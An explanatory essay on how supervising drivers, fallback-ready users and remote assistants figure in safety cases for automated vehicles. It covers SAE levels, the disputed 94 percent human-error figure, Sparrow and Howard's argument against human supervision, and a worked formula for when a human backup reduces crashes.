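# Human intervention in the safety case for autonomous vehicles

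## The human roles in automated driving, and what a safety case is

In automated driving, hardware and software steer, brake, accelerate and watch the road in place of a person. Companies that build automated vehicles commonly justify them by citing the errors of human drivers, but the vehicles still depend on owners who supervise from the driver's seat, employees who ride along in test vehicles, and staff in distant control rooms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Whoever writes one for an automated vehicle has to decide how much of the vehicle's safety to attribute to the people it depends on.

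"Human intervention", the usual phrase for what these people do, is too broad. It covers both grabbing the wheel of a car that is drifting towards a barrier and clicking an answer to a prompt from a robotaxi that has stopped at the kerb. These acts differ greatly in the time they allow and the attention they need. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot realistically handle every traffic situation that a driver in the vehicle can, which is why people are involved.

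### The driving task and the operational design domain

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, a set of definitions that the engineering society SAE International maintains. SAE International (2021) defines the "dynamic driving task" as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and lists six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn or signals. Choosing a destination is not part of the task, so a passenger who tells a robotaxi where to go is not driving it. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job.

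An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task on a sustained basis, usually within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and traffic for which it was designed. The domain might be dense traffic on a controlled-access freeway, or a defined area of a city. Because the domain includes weather, a snowstorm can put a vehicle outside it even on a road the system was designed for.

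### Levels 2, 3 and 4

J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here, and they are easiest to tell apart by who must act when the system cannot handle a situation.

When something goes wrong at level 2, the driver must act at once and without any prompt. The machine controls steering and speed, but the driver does the rest of the driving task, most importantly watching the road. At level 3 the machine performs the whole task within its domain and the person may look away, but must drive again when the vehicle sends a takeover request or when something in it has obviously broken. At level 4 the machine must handle the problem itself, if necessary by ending the trip. SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), the newest edition, rewrote its short descriptors along similar lines. The level 2 descriptor now includes "continual driver supervision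 necessary", and the level 4 descriptor describes human driving as "not needed to mitigate risk", though the edition warns that these descriptors are not the definitions.

Some level 3 cars can pull over without help when there is a free shoulder beside them. They are still not level 4, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, an entry in a European online glossary, because they cannot guarantee the same result where the road has no shoulder. A level 4 car must guarantee it everywhere in its domain.

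An SAE level applies to the driving feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can offer level 2 on the motorway and level 4 in a parking garage. The level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever that person actually does. In SAE International's own example, a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Level 2 therefore specifies who should be watching the road, but only observation can establish whether anyone is. The 2026 edition of the taxonomy states that it is not a safety standard.

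Level 2 systems are common, while level 3 systems are scarce. Chinese government data from July 2026 show level 2 systems in 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the first carmakers to win European approval for level 3, have paused its development because of cost and weak demand, as the Greek business site newmoney's *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2* reports. The Chinese makers Changan and BAIC run level 3 systems under conditional permits. United Nations rules that take effect in 2027 will open the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Australia to sales of level 3 and level 4 cars.

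### Four human jobs

The first role is the supervising driver. Ford's BlueCruise steers and keeps its distance while the driver's hands rest in their lap, and the Greek motoring site Autotypos' *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε* classifies it as level 2, hands-free but still needing a driver. Suppose such a car is travelling at 110 km/h and its software fails to react to a lorry standing 100 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 58 metres. The car covers the other 42 in roughly 1.4 seconds, so the driver has that long to notice that the car is not slowing, decide that it won't, and reach the pedal.

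A safety driver watches in the same way and has the same second or two to react, but is a trained employee working with a prototype. For example, the driver might keep a foot over the brake while a prototype robotaxi attempts a left turn across oncoming traffic. The prototype may well be a level 4 design, meant to need no supervision once it is finished. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, puts supervising drivers and safety drivers in one category. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* treats people as supervisors if they have a duty to step in even when the vehicle does not ask for help.

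A fallback-ready user has no such duty. A commuter might be answering email while a level 3 car creeps through a traffic jam. When the jam clears and the car is about to leave its domain, it issues a takeover request. The commuter must be qualified to drive and receptive to the request. The SAE definition reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) also requires the user to be receptive to evident vehicle failures, which may occur without a request. SAE's table of roles, as reprinted in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, requires only that the user respond "in a timely manner". UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for level 3 lane-keeping systems, is more specific. If the user does not react, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it may begin its own emergency stop, except after a severe failure.

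J3016 describes remote assistance as "event-driven": a person provides information or advice when the ADS meets something it cannot manage. For example, a robotaxi comes up behind a stopped vehicle and its software cannot tell whether this is a school bus, for which it would have to wait. It sends the question to an operations centre, where an employee looks at the camera images and answers, and the robotaxi drives on by itself. In August, the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) published guidance on how companies should qualify, assess and retrain remote assistants.

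| Job | Watches continuously? | Who starts the intervention | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Yes | The person | Often a second or two |
| Safety driver | Yes | The person | Often a second or two |
| Fallback-ready user | No | The vehicle, by a takeover request; the person, after an evident failure | About ten seconds after a request under the UN rule; no set minimum after a severe failure |
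| Remote assistant | No | The vehicle, by a query | As long as the vehicle can safely wait |

The second and third columns matter more to a safety case than the last one. A supervising driver or a safety driver can catch an error that the system has not detected, but a remote assistant cannot, and a fallback-ready user can only if the fault is obvious from the seat. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and drives on, it sends no request for help, and a fallback-ready user who is reading keeps reading. A company that relies on a remote assistant or a fallback-ready user must first show that its system reliably detects when it needs help.

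In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time, often with a wheel and pedals. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from remote assistance by how the vehicle uses the information it receives. A remote assistant's advice goes into the automated system, which still works out its own steering and braking, while a remote driver's commands replace that work. The remote driver needs a continuous view of the road and a fast connection, and has even less time to react than a driver in the vehicle because the connection adds a delay.

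Some actions, such as ordering a vehicle to stop or releasing it to move off again, fall between remote assistance and remote driving. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that calls these "remote intervention". Koopman objects to sorting remote staff into "assistants" and "drivers". Telling a robotaxi that a light is red seems to him to be part of the driving task, and he and the industry disagree about how much responsibility comes with it. He also points out that you can tell little about a fleet's staffing from a level 4 label. A level 4 fleet may employ safety drivers during testing, remote assistants in service, and crews who travel to stuck vehicles. After a crash, someone may have to check whether a person is trapped under the car, where its sensors cannot detect them.

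### The minimal risk condition

In J3016, a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot continue its trip. A level 4 system must be able to reach this state without human help. At level 3, the fallback-ready user may have to bring the vehicle to it, and if that person never responds, the car may stop in its lane. SAE International classes such a stop as a "failure mitigation strategy", which falls short of a minimal risk condition.

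The word "minimal" is easy to misread, because it means the lowest risk available, which can still be too high. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated vehicle arrives at roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it in. Halfway through, the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the ADS cannot plan a proper stop either, because it was not designed for these surroundings. If the vehicle keeps rolling, it may hit a worker. If it brakes as hard as it can, the car behind may run into it. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car following. They varied the braking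 force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, under their assumptions, braking this way can be unsafe.

Their remedy is to let a vehicle go only where it can make an adequate stop on its own, with or without the link. That seems right, though it makes remote help somewhat less appealing, since roadworks are exactly where a company would like to use it.

A stopped vehicle can also do harm without hitting anything. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) quotes the letter's finding of "a clear pattern" of interference. The SAE definition mentions only the risk of a crash, which may be very low for a car stopped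 in front of a fire station.

The concept is imprecise in other ways. A post at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls it ambiguous, and Brettin and colleagues found that technical documents disagree on whether a user, the ADS, or a separate, dedicated system is supposed to bring the condition about. A safety case that relies on "the vehicle will stop" therefore has to specify where the vehicle stops, what is behind it at the time, and who or what brings it there.

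### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case ties a claim to evidence by means of an argument, within a stated context. Here is an invented one, cut down to three lines, for a level 3 car on a motorway:

- Claim: when the lane markings run out, the car does not leave its lane out of control.
- Argument: the system detects the missing markings early enough to send a takeover request, and if nobody responds it slows to a stop along the mapped lane.
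- Evidence: track tests of the detection, takeover trials with ordinary owners, and tests of the stop with no one responding.

A real safety case has many such claims, with the lower ones supporting the higher, and engineers often draw it as a diagram. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety case must show how each test report bears on the risk, so a collection of reports is not enough. They also separate the argument that the risk is low from the argument that this conclusion deserves confidence. If the company in the example had run its takeover trials with its own test engineers, the three lines would read almost the same, but the evidence would be much weaker because the people who buy the car are not test engineers. UL 4600 is a standard that sets criteria for judging whether an autonomous product's safety case is acceptable.

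For road vehicles, "safe" means the absence of unreasonable risk. The definition that Loba and colleagues quote calls a risk unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". When companies tell the public that their vehicles are safer than people, they are comparing average crashes per mile. A fleet could crash much less often than human drivers and still have one hazard that no engineer should approve, such as a tendency to drive into emergency scenes. According to Global Times, China's new mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4, in force from July 2027, requires a system both to perform at least as well as a competent and attentive human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk, and manufacturers face a review of their safety case.

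The public comparison is easy to find, but companies mostly keep the engineering document internal. Loba and colleagues observe that manufacturers' published safety reports often only imply their line of argument. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, published the structure of its argument but not the evidence for its claims. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that PlusAI, which is preparing trucks for a 2027 launch, published a "Safety Case Readiness" score of 93.4 percent for the first half of 2026. The score shows that the company considers its safety case nearly finished, but not which claims are still open or whether any of them depends on a person.

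## Is it a contradiction to replace human drivers and keep a human backup?

The usual case for automated driving starts from human error, so it is awkward that the vehicles still depend on people. Written out in steps, the objection runs like this:

1. Human drivers cause most crashes.
2. Machines drive better than people.
3. So machines should drive, and people should not.
4. But the machine relies on a person when driving is hardest.
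5. So the vehicle's safety rests on the part that the argument began by calling unreliable.

Companies supply the first three lines themselves, and industry witnesses gave versions of them at a US Senate hearing in February 2026. Moravy (2026), in *Testimony of Lars Moravy*, described Tesla's vision of vehicles that "eliminate human error", which he called the leading cause of traffic deaths. Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, was a little more careful in *Written Testimony*, writing that errors such as impairment, distraction and speeding "contribute to" the vast majority of preventable road deaths. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, proposed "removing human error from the equation" on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association.

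Whether the machine relies on a person depends on the product. Brooks (2026), testifying to a House subcommittee for the Center for Auto Safety, pointed out that level 2 and level 3 cars both need someone who can take over the driving within seconds. Farrah reserves the term "autonomous vehicle" for levels 4 and 5, where nobody expects a human to supervise. On his definition, the objection doesn't apply to his members' robotaxis, at least as far as supervising drivers are concerned. But robotaxis do rely on remote staff. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a cluster of 20 Cruise robotaxis that lost their connection to the company's operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam. Those cars needed people to get them moving again,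 but the objection is most serious for level 2 cars, which need their drivers to prevent crashes.

In his testimony, Moravy's evidence for removing the driver came from cars that still had one. To show what automated driving can do, he cited cars running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which he said cover 5.1 million miles per major collision. He also classified that product as level 2 and distinguished it from an unsupervised version that needs no attentive driver. In a 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, senators also complained that Tesla's leaders had called a car using the system "10x safer" than a human-driven one while the company warned customers that they must actively supervise it.

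### The 94 percent figure

People who claim that humans cause most crashes usually cite a figure of 94 percent, which comes from a short NHTSA statistical memo, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally picked one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. This is often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, give or take 2.2 points, and to a vehicle and to the road or weather in about 2 percent each. They could not determine it in the rest.

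Suppose a driver on worn tyres takes a wet bend too fast and crashes, where a fallen warning sign has not been replaced. The critical reason is likely to be "too fast for the curve", and the crash is counted in the 94 percent. The driver would have got round the bend at a lower speed, but might also have done so if the sign had been in place. The researchers recorded such background factors separately, and the 94 percent figure leaves them out.

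NHTSA said that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as a finding of fault. It also acknowledged that nobody had inspected the vehicles in detail. The researchers checked only the outside, so they saw bald tyres but mostly missed internal faults. Three years later the agency reissued the memo with the same numbers and more warnings. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018) explains that the survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight to which an ambulance had been sent and in which at least one light vehicle needed towing, so it included few minor crashes.

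The warnings had little effect. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, state agencies and the federal Department of Transportation restated the finding as 94 percent of serious crashes being "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. NHTSA did the same on its website, in a section on the safety potential of automation. A resident of Weston, Maine, sent NHTSA's memo to the state legislature to argue that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety, even though the underlying survey involved hardly any inspection of the vehicles.

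In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called the figure misleading and asked the department to stop using it. NHTSA took it down within days, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). Homendy told the site that citing the number excuses the planners, engineers and regulators who also shape a crash, and that automated-vehicle companies had seized on it to claim that their cars would fix the problem. She offered no alternative percentage. Vice went further and called the statistic "made up", but it is a real estimate, with a margin of error, of something narrower than people assume.

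The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), the notice for the February hearing, still attributes about 94 percent of "all traffic crashes" to human error and says that fully autonomous vehicles could save lives by removing it.

Even read correctly, the figure supports the industry's case less than this suggests, because it does not show that a machine would have avoided the crashes in which a driver made the last mistake, or that it would not have had different ones. Cummings argues in IEEE Spectrum that automation moves human error from the end of the chain to its beginning, where programmers make mistakes that stay hidden until a particular situation exposes them. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser measurements.

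The figure doesn't help the critics either, because it is a share of crashes and doesn't measure how often people fail. Drivers can make the last mistake in nearly every crash and still rarely make such mistakes. A survey of crashes leaves out the drivers who saw the lorry braking and stopped in time. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* reports that drivers in four US cities had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles in an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). That is roughly one crash every 250,000 miles, and drivers handle a great many hazards over that distance.

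The answer also depends on which humans are meant. IIHS's president, quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, described the drivers in the comparison as people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". A company can keep a drunk person out of the seat of its test vehicle, but it has much less control over who sits behind the wheel of a car it has sold.

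Critics can make a stronger argument from a less famous part of NHTSA's memo. Among crashes assigned to drivers, the researchers attributed 41 percent to recognition errors, such as inattention, distraction and failing to keep a proper lookout. Decision errors, such as misjudging a gap, made up 33 percent. Poor control of the car, such as oversteering, accounted for only 11 percent, and another 7 percent fell into a category that was mainly drivers falling asleep. A level 2 system takes over controlling the car, where errors are seldom the last event in the chain leading to a crash, and leaves people to keep a lookout, where errors most often are. These figures are shares of crashes, not failure rates, so they don't show how well a supervising driver will watch. But they are a reason to ask, and a company that blames crashes on distracted drivers can hardly dismiss the question.

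### Sparrow and Howard's dilemma

The philosophical version of the argument has no place for a human backup. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) ask what would follow if driverless vehicles saved lives as the industry promises. They argue that selling driverless vehicles is unethical as long as the vehicles are less safe than human drivers, and that driving by hand should be illegal once the vehicles are safer for other people on the road.

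Most people already accept the principle behind the second half, even if the claim itself sounds extreme. You may take risks with your own life, but you have a much weaker right to impose risks on strangers who have not agreed to them. Sparrow and Howard think this is why laws against drunk driving are so popular, since a drunk driver endangers others for no good reason. If a car could drive itself more safely than its owner, an owner who took the wheel would also endanger others for no good reason, even when sober. The "drunk robot" of their title is the human driver, compared with the machine.

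Sparrow and Howard expect the courts to act against human driving before legislatures do. Someone hurt by a human driver might sue the driver, arguing that it was negligent to take the wheel when the car could have driven itself, or sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel. Insurers would charge less to people who gave up driving. Sparrow and Howard concede that an outright ban is politically unlikely, because people keep their cars for about a decade and some are very attached to them. They therefore predict rules for new cars first.

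"Safer than human drivers" could mean safer than the average driver, most drivers, or even the best driver. A small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. A consequentialist, who judges a policy by its total results, would release the machine as soon as doing so reduced the number of deaths. A Kantian might object that careful drivers who switched would be taking on extra risk for other people's benefit, and would wait until the machine was better than most drivers, or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard expect machines to progress quickly from better than average to better than the best, so they don't think the disagreement will delay release for long. They give little evidence for this beyond the general pace of progress in computer science.

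Both halves of the dilemma compare a machine driving alone with a person driving alone, so neither covers a machine driving while a person watches it. Sparrow and Howard know this and spend the first part of their paper arguing that human supervision will not work.

Their main reason is that an ordinary person who supervises a car that is "99.9% reliable" will soon stop paying attention. People stop noticing things that don't affect what they are doing, and the road doesn't affect what a passenger is doing until something goes wrong. They also cite estimates that a person whose attention has lapsed needs at least 2 seconds, and perhaps more than 30, to work out what is happening on the road. Even the lowest estimate is longer than the roughly 1.4 seconds the driver had in the earlier example of the stationary lorry.

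A planned handover avoids some of this. A car that drives only on freeways can warn its owner well before the exit. But Sparrow and Howard point out that a car cannot give much warning of a sudden hailstorm, unexpected roadworks, or a child who runs out from behind a parked car, and that with enough vehicles on the road even very rare events are bound to happen. They also expect people to lose driving skill as they drive less, and to use the cars in ways that rule out a human backup, such as sending children to school alone or riding while asleep or drunk.

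A car could check that its driver is watching, by tracking gaze or sensing hands on the wheel, and stop if the driver isn't. Sparrow and Howard answer that owners may find ways to defeat the monitoring. Their deeper objection is that anyone who has to watch the road might as well drive, so buyers will turn against cars that demand it. So far, there is little sign of this. Most new passenger cars sold in China now have level 2 systems, by the government figures mentioned earlier, though buyers may not like the systems their cars come with.

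In a footnote, they dismiss "teleoperation" as implausible. A distant operator would probably be responsible for many vehicles at once, and would know even less about the scene than a distracted person sitting in the car. Staffing a large fleet would be difficult, and customers might not like the idea. These objections apply to remote driving in an emergency, when someone has to grasp the situation and act within a second or two, but not to remote assistance, where the vehicle can wait for an answer.

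Sparrow and Howard conclude that the safest course is to sell only vehicles that need no attention from the people inside. Their reasoning is strongest against relying on ordinary owners, since they allow that professionals, such as airline pilots or engineers paid to monitor test vehicles, may keep their attention from drifting "to a certain extent". Most of their case against supervision is a prediction about how people will behave. If that prediction is right, humans make bad backups, but it would not follow that any backup has to be bad, or that a worse driver can never make a better driver safer.

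### When a backup makes the vehicle safer

If a machine driving alone would crash *a* times per million miles, and a supervising driver prevents a share *q* of those crashes, then *a*(1 − *q*) of them still happen. The share *q* is the catch rate.

The driver also causes some. People sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, for instance by stamping on the brake for a plastic bag with a van close behind. Let *b* be the number of needless interventions per million miles, and *h* the chance that any one of them causes a crash. They add *bh* crashes, so that:

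combined crash rate = *a*(1 − *q*) + *bh*

The backup makes the vehicle safer only if it prevents more crashes than it causes (*aq* > *bh*). The break-even catch rate is therefore *bh*/*a*.

In an invented example, a human driving alone has 4 crashes per million miles. A supervising driver makes 10 needless interventions per million miles, and one in a hundred of them causes a crash, so *bh* is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The table shows four combinations of machine and supervisor.

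| Machine alone (*a*) | Catch rate (*q*) | Crashes missed, *a*(1 − *q*) | Crashes caused, *bh* | Combined rate | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.005 |

The top row is a counterexample to the objection's inference. The machine alone has 1 crash per million miles and the human alone has 4, so the human is the worse driver. The human is also a poor backup, missing seven crashes out of ten. Yet the combined rate is 0.8, which is lower than either rate alone. The backup does not have to drive better than the machine, as long as they prevent some of its crashes and cause few new ones.

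If the same person catches only one crash in twenty, the combined rate rises to 1.05, and the vehicle would be safer with nobody watching. The supervised vehicle would still be far safer than a human driving alone. People who argue about whether a backup "works" often switch between these two comparisons. A company could truthfully advertise that its supervised car has about a quarter of the human crash rate even if the supervision made it slightly less safe.

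If the machine improves to 0.2 crashes per million miles, a driver who catches three in ten goes from useful to hazardous, because the combined rate is 0.24. There are fewer crashes left to prevent and just as many needless interventions, so the break-even catch rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the machine's own rate fell below 0.1, even a driver who caught everything would do more harm than good. This is the situation Sparrow and Howard have in mind when they say that a person who takes the wheel of a very safe car endangers others.

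The bottom row of the table is the hard case for them. The machine has 20 crashes per million miles, five times the human rate, and nobody should let it drive alone. With a supervisor who catches nine in ten, the rate falls to 2.1. A rule against selling any machine that is worse than a human driver would keep this car off the market, even though the car and its supervisor would have about half as many crashes as a human driver. But to match the human rate of 4, the supervisor must catch at least 80.5 percent of the machine's would-be crashes. At 80 percent, the combined rate is 4.1, slightly worse than a human driver's.

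At twenty would-be crashes per million miles, or one every 50,000 miles, someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would have to be ready to prevent a crash about once in four years. With the machine that has 1 crash per million miles, that becomes once in 80 years. The worse machine probably makes plenty of smaller mistakes that keep its driver alert, but the driver of the better one may never see a reason to watch the road.

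People see no contradiction in the reverse arrangement, where automatic emergency braking makes a human driver safer even though it cannot drive. In a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Senator Cantwell credited it with reducing injuries from rear collisions by 60 percent. The same formula applies, with *a* as the human's crash rate and *q* as the share of those crashes the brake prevents. Machines also intervene needlessly. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and may be hit from behind, much as it might if a person braked hard for a plastic bag.

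### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The example holds *b* and *h* fixed while the machine gets better, but they may well change. A driver who trusts the car more will probably interfere with it less. Suppose that, with the machine at 0.2 crashes per million miles, needless interventions fall from 10 to 2. The backup then causes only 0.02 crashes, and a driver who catches three in ten brings the combined rate to 0.16, which is lower than the machine's rate alone. So the claim that a backup becomes harmful once the machine is good enough depends on people still interfering at the old rate.

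A human backup can also become harmful if drivers lose their skill, as Sparrow and Howard predict, because each intervention becomes more dangerous. If the chance that a needless intervention causes a crash rises from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, the driver who cut the 1-crash machine's crashes from 1 to 0.8 will instead raise them to 1.1.

A supervisor who intervenes more readily will prevent more crashes but can also cause more. With the 1-crash machine, a driver who catches six in ten crashes but intervenes needlessly 50 times per million miles misses 0.4 crashes and causes 0.5. The total of 0.9 crashes per million miles is worse than with the calmer driver who catches three in ten. A company that trains its safety drivers to intervene at the slightest doubt is making this trade-off, which may be sensible for a dangerous prototype but not for a mature vehicle.

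The formula also gives every crash the same weight. Suppose the supervisor prevents a few high-speed collisions but causes a larger number of dented bumpers. The backup then increases the total number of crashes, but most people would still want it. A real safety case would have to weight crashes by severity, and *q* might be quite different for serious crashes.

Finally, the machine's own crash rate, *a*, has to be the same with and without the backup. But the presence of a person affects where a company sends the vehicle. A prototype with a safety driver aboard may take on busy junctions that its developers would never let it attempt empty. That is a reasonable way to test, but it means that *a* can differ for the same vehicle with and without supervision.

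### When the human and the machine fail together

The most important assumption is easy to miss because it is in the definition of the catch rate, *q*. This is the share of *the machine's* would-be crashes that the person prevents. It equals the share of hazards in general that a person handles well only if the machine's failures are no harder for people than other hazards are.

Suppose a company stages hazards on a test track in clear daylight and finds that its drivers catch nine in ten. It enters 0.9 in the formula for the machine with 20 crashes per million miles and gets a reassuring combined rate of 2.1. But suppose four-fifths of the machine's would-be crashes happen when it faces a low sun, and the driver, squinting into the same sun, catches only one in ten of those. The test measured only the kind of hazard that makes up the other fifth, so the real catch rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2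 × 0.9 = 0.26. The combined rate is then 14.9 crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate of a human driving alone.

The machine and the person do much better together when they fail for unrelated reasons. The Cruise robotaxi that hit the bus is a good example. Its software misjudged the length of the bus, but an attentive person would have seen the bus in front without needing to estimate its length. Errors of this kind are hard to understand from the outside, but a person who is watching can easily catch them.

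Jacobs reports that in the IIHS analysis, a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, although Waymo's vehicles carry sensors that do not need visible light. This is weak evidence that the vehicles have trouble in the dark, because it compares shares of crashes rather than crash rates, and the robotaxis may do more of their driving at night. If they do have trouble, a human backup is a poor remedy, because people see badly in the dark too.

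Sun and darkness affect both the driver and the automation, but the automation can also cause the driver to fail. A driver whose car handles thousands of miles without trouble learns that watching is pointless, and is then looking elsewhere when it fails. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using the BlueCruise hands-free system hit stopped vehicles in two crashes in 2024, in Texas and Pennsylvania, killing three people. The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. Opening the hearing, Homendy said that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to be focused on their phones or the car's screen, and that the systems are conveniences more than safety features.

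The two crashes can't be used to estimate how often drivers catch the system's mistakes. They came to public notice because the backup failed, and nobody investigates the stopped cars that BlueCruise drivers saw in time. Records of the failures are also incomplete. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires these systems to record crash data, so manufacturers often lack the information they need to report a crash. The crashes do show that driver and machine failures can be linked. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the chance that both miss a stopped car by multiplying the machine's chance of missing it by an ordinary driver's.

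The link also means that *q* can fall as the machine improves. In the earlier example, the machine had 20 crashes per million miles and the driver caught nine in ten, for a combined rate of 2.1. Suppose engineers halve the machine's crash rate to 10, but the smoother ride relaxes the driver and the catch rate slips from 0.9 to 0.7. The combined rate is then 10 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.1, about 50% higher than before. This drop in the catch rate is only an illustration, and experiments would have to show how quickly attention really fades.

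### A dispute about the catch rate

There is no contradiction in replacing human drivers and keeping a human backup. People can drive worse than a machine and still make it safer, as in the pair with 0.8 crashes per million miles. Driving and serving as a backup are different jobs, and people can fail at them at different rates, so it doesn't follow that unreliable drivers are an unreliable backup. The arrangement may still be a bad bet, and how bad depends mostly on *q*.

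Sparrow and Howard, then, disagree with the carmakers about the catch rate. Sparrow and Howard think an ordinary owner's catch rate will fall towards zero as the car improves. A carmaker that sells a level 2 system and relies on the driver for safety assumes the rate will stay high enough. Each could be right about different cars, or about the same car in different years. The worst time may be in the middle, when the car is good enough for its owner to stop watching but still crashes too often to drive unsupervised.

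The company has to justify its position more fully than its critics do, because it relies on the human backup. If it tells the public that drivers are too distracted to drive, it needs a reason to think they will be attentive enough to supervise, which is duller. For a safety driver, it can point to training, short shifts and the threat of losing a job, while for the owner of a level 2 car, it has instructions that the owner may not have read, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, and an alarm.

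With a fallback-ready user or a remote assistant, *q* has two parts, because the person learns of most problems only when the vehicle alerts them. Suppose a level 3 car detects four in ten of its would-be crashes early enough to send a takeover request, and the person deals with nine in ten of those. The catch rate, *q*, is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A person who never failed would raise it only to 0.4, so improving the car's detection of problems could help much more than giving its user more training.

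## What "safer than a human driver" means, and what the driverless record shows

The formula for a human backup starts from *a*, the rate at which the machine would crash if it drove alone. Crash records from driverless robotaxis give the closest estimate of that rate, because nobody sits at the wheel to prevent crashes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes far more about its driverless mileage than its competitors do, and most of its results are very good. Whether they show that its vehicles are "safer than a human driver" depends on which human drivers they are compared with and what counts as safe.

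### Which driver, and which kind of safety?

The usual benchmark is the average driver on the same roads, with impaired drivers included in the average. Waymo uses it to estimate how the number of crashes would change if robotaxis replaced some of the driving that people do now.

A careful and competent driver is harder to beat than the average driver, and China's new mandatory standard uses the former as its benchmark. In a hypothetical city, people have 4 crashes per million miles. Impaired drivers cover 5 percent of the miles and have 30 crashes per million, which leaves everyone else with about 2.6. A robotaxi with 3 would reduce the city's crashes if it replaced a typical mix of driving, but a sober driver who switched to the robotaxi would be in slightly more crashes than before. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says local figures are hard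 to produce because they require an estimate of how many miles impaired people drive in each city.

Waymo also compares its software with a modelled human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict") in particular conflicts, such as a car pulling out of a side street. The modelled driver is sober and already looking at the hazard, which is true of real drivers only some of the time. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

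A very attentive driver may still not be a careful one. A Waymo car that hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica was travelling at about 17 mph when it braked, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Researchers could use a model of reactions to estimate whether an alert person travelling at 17 mph would also have hit the child, but a careful person might have passed the school at 10 mph.

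The other two standards deal with how to add up harm. Positive risk balance requires that automated driving cause less harm overall than the driving it replaces, so a large reduction in harm in one place can offset more harm in another. Absence of unreasonable risk, the engineering standard described earlier, doesn't allow this.

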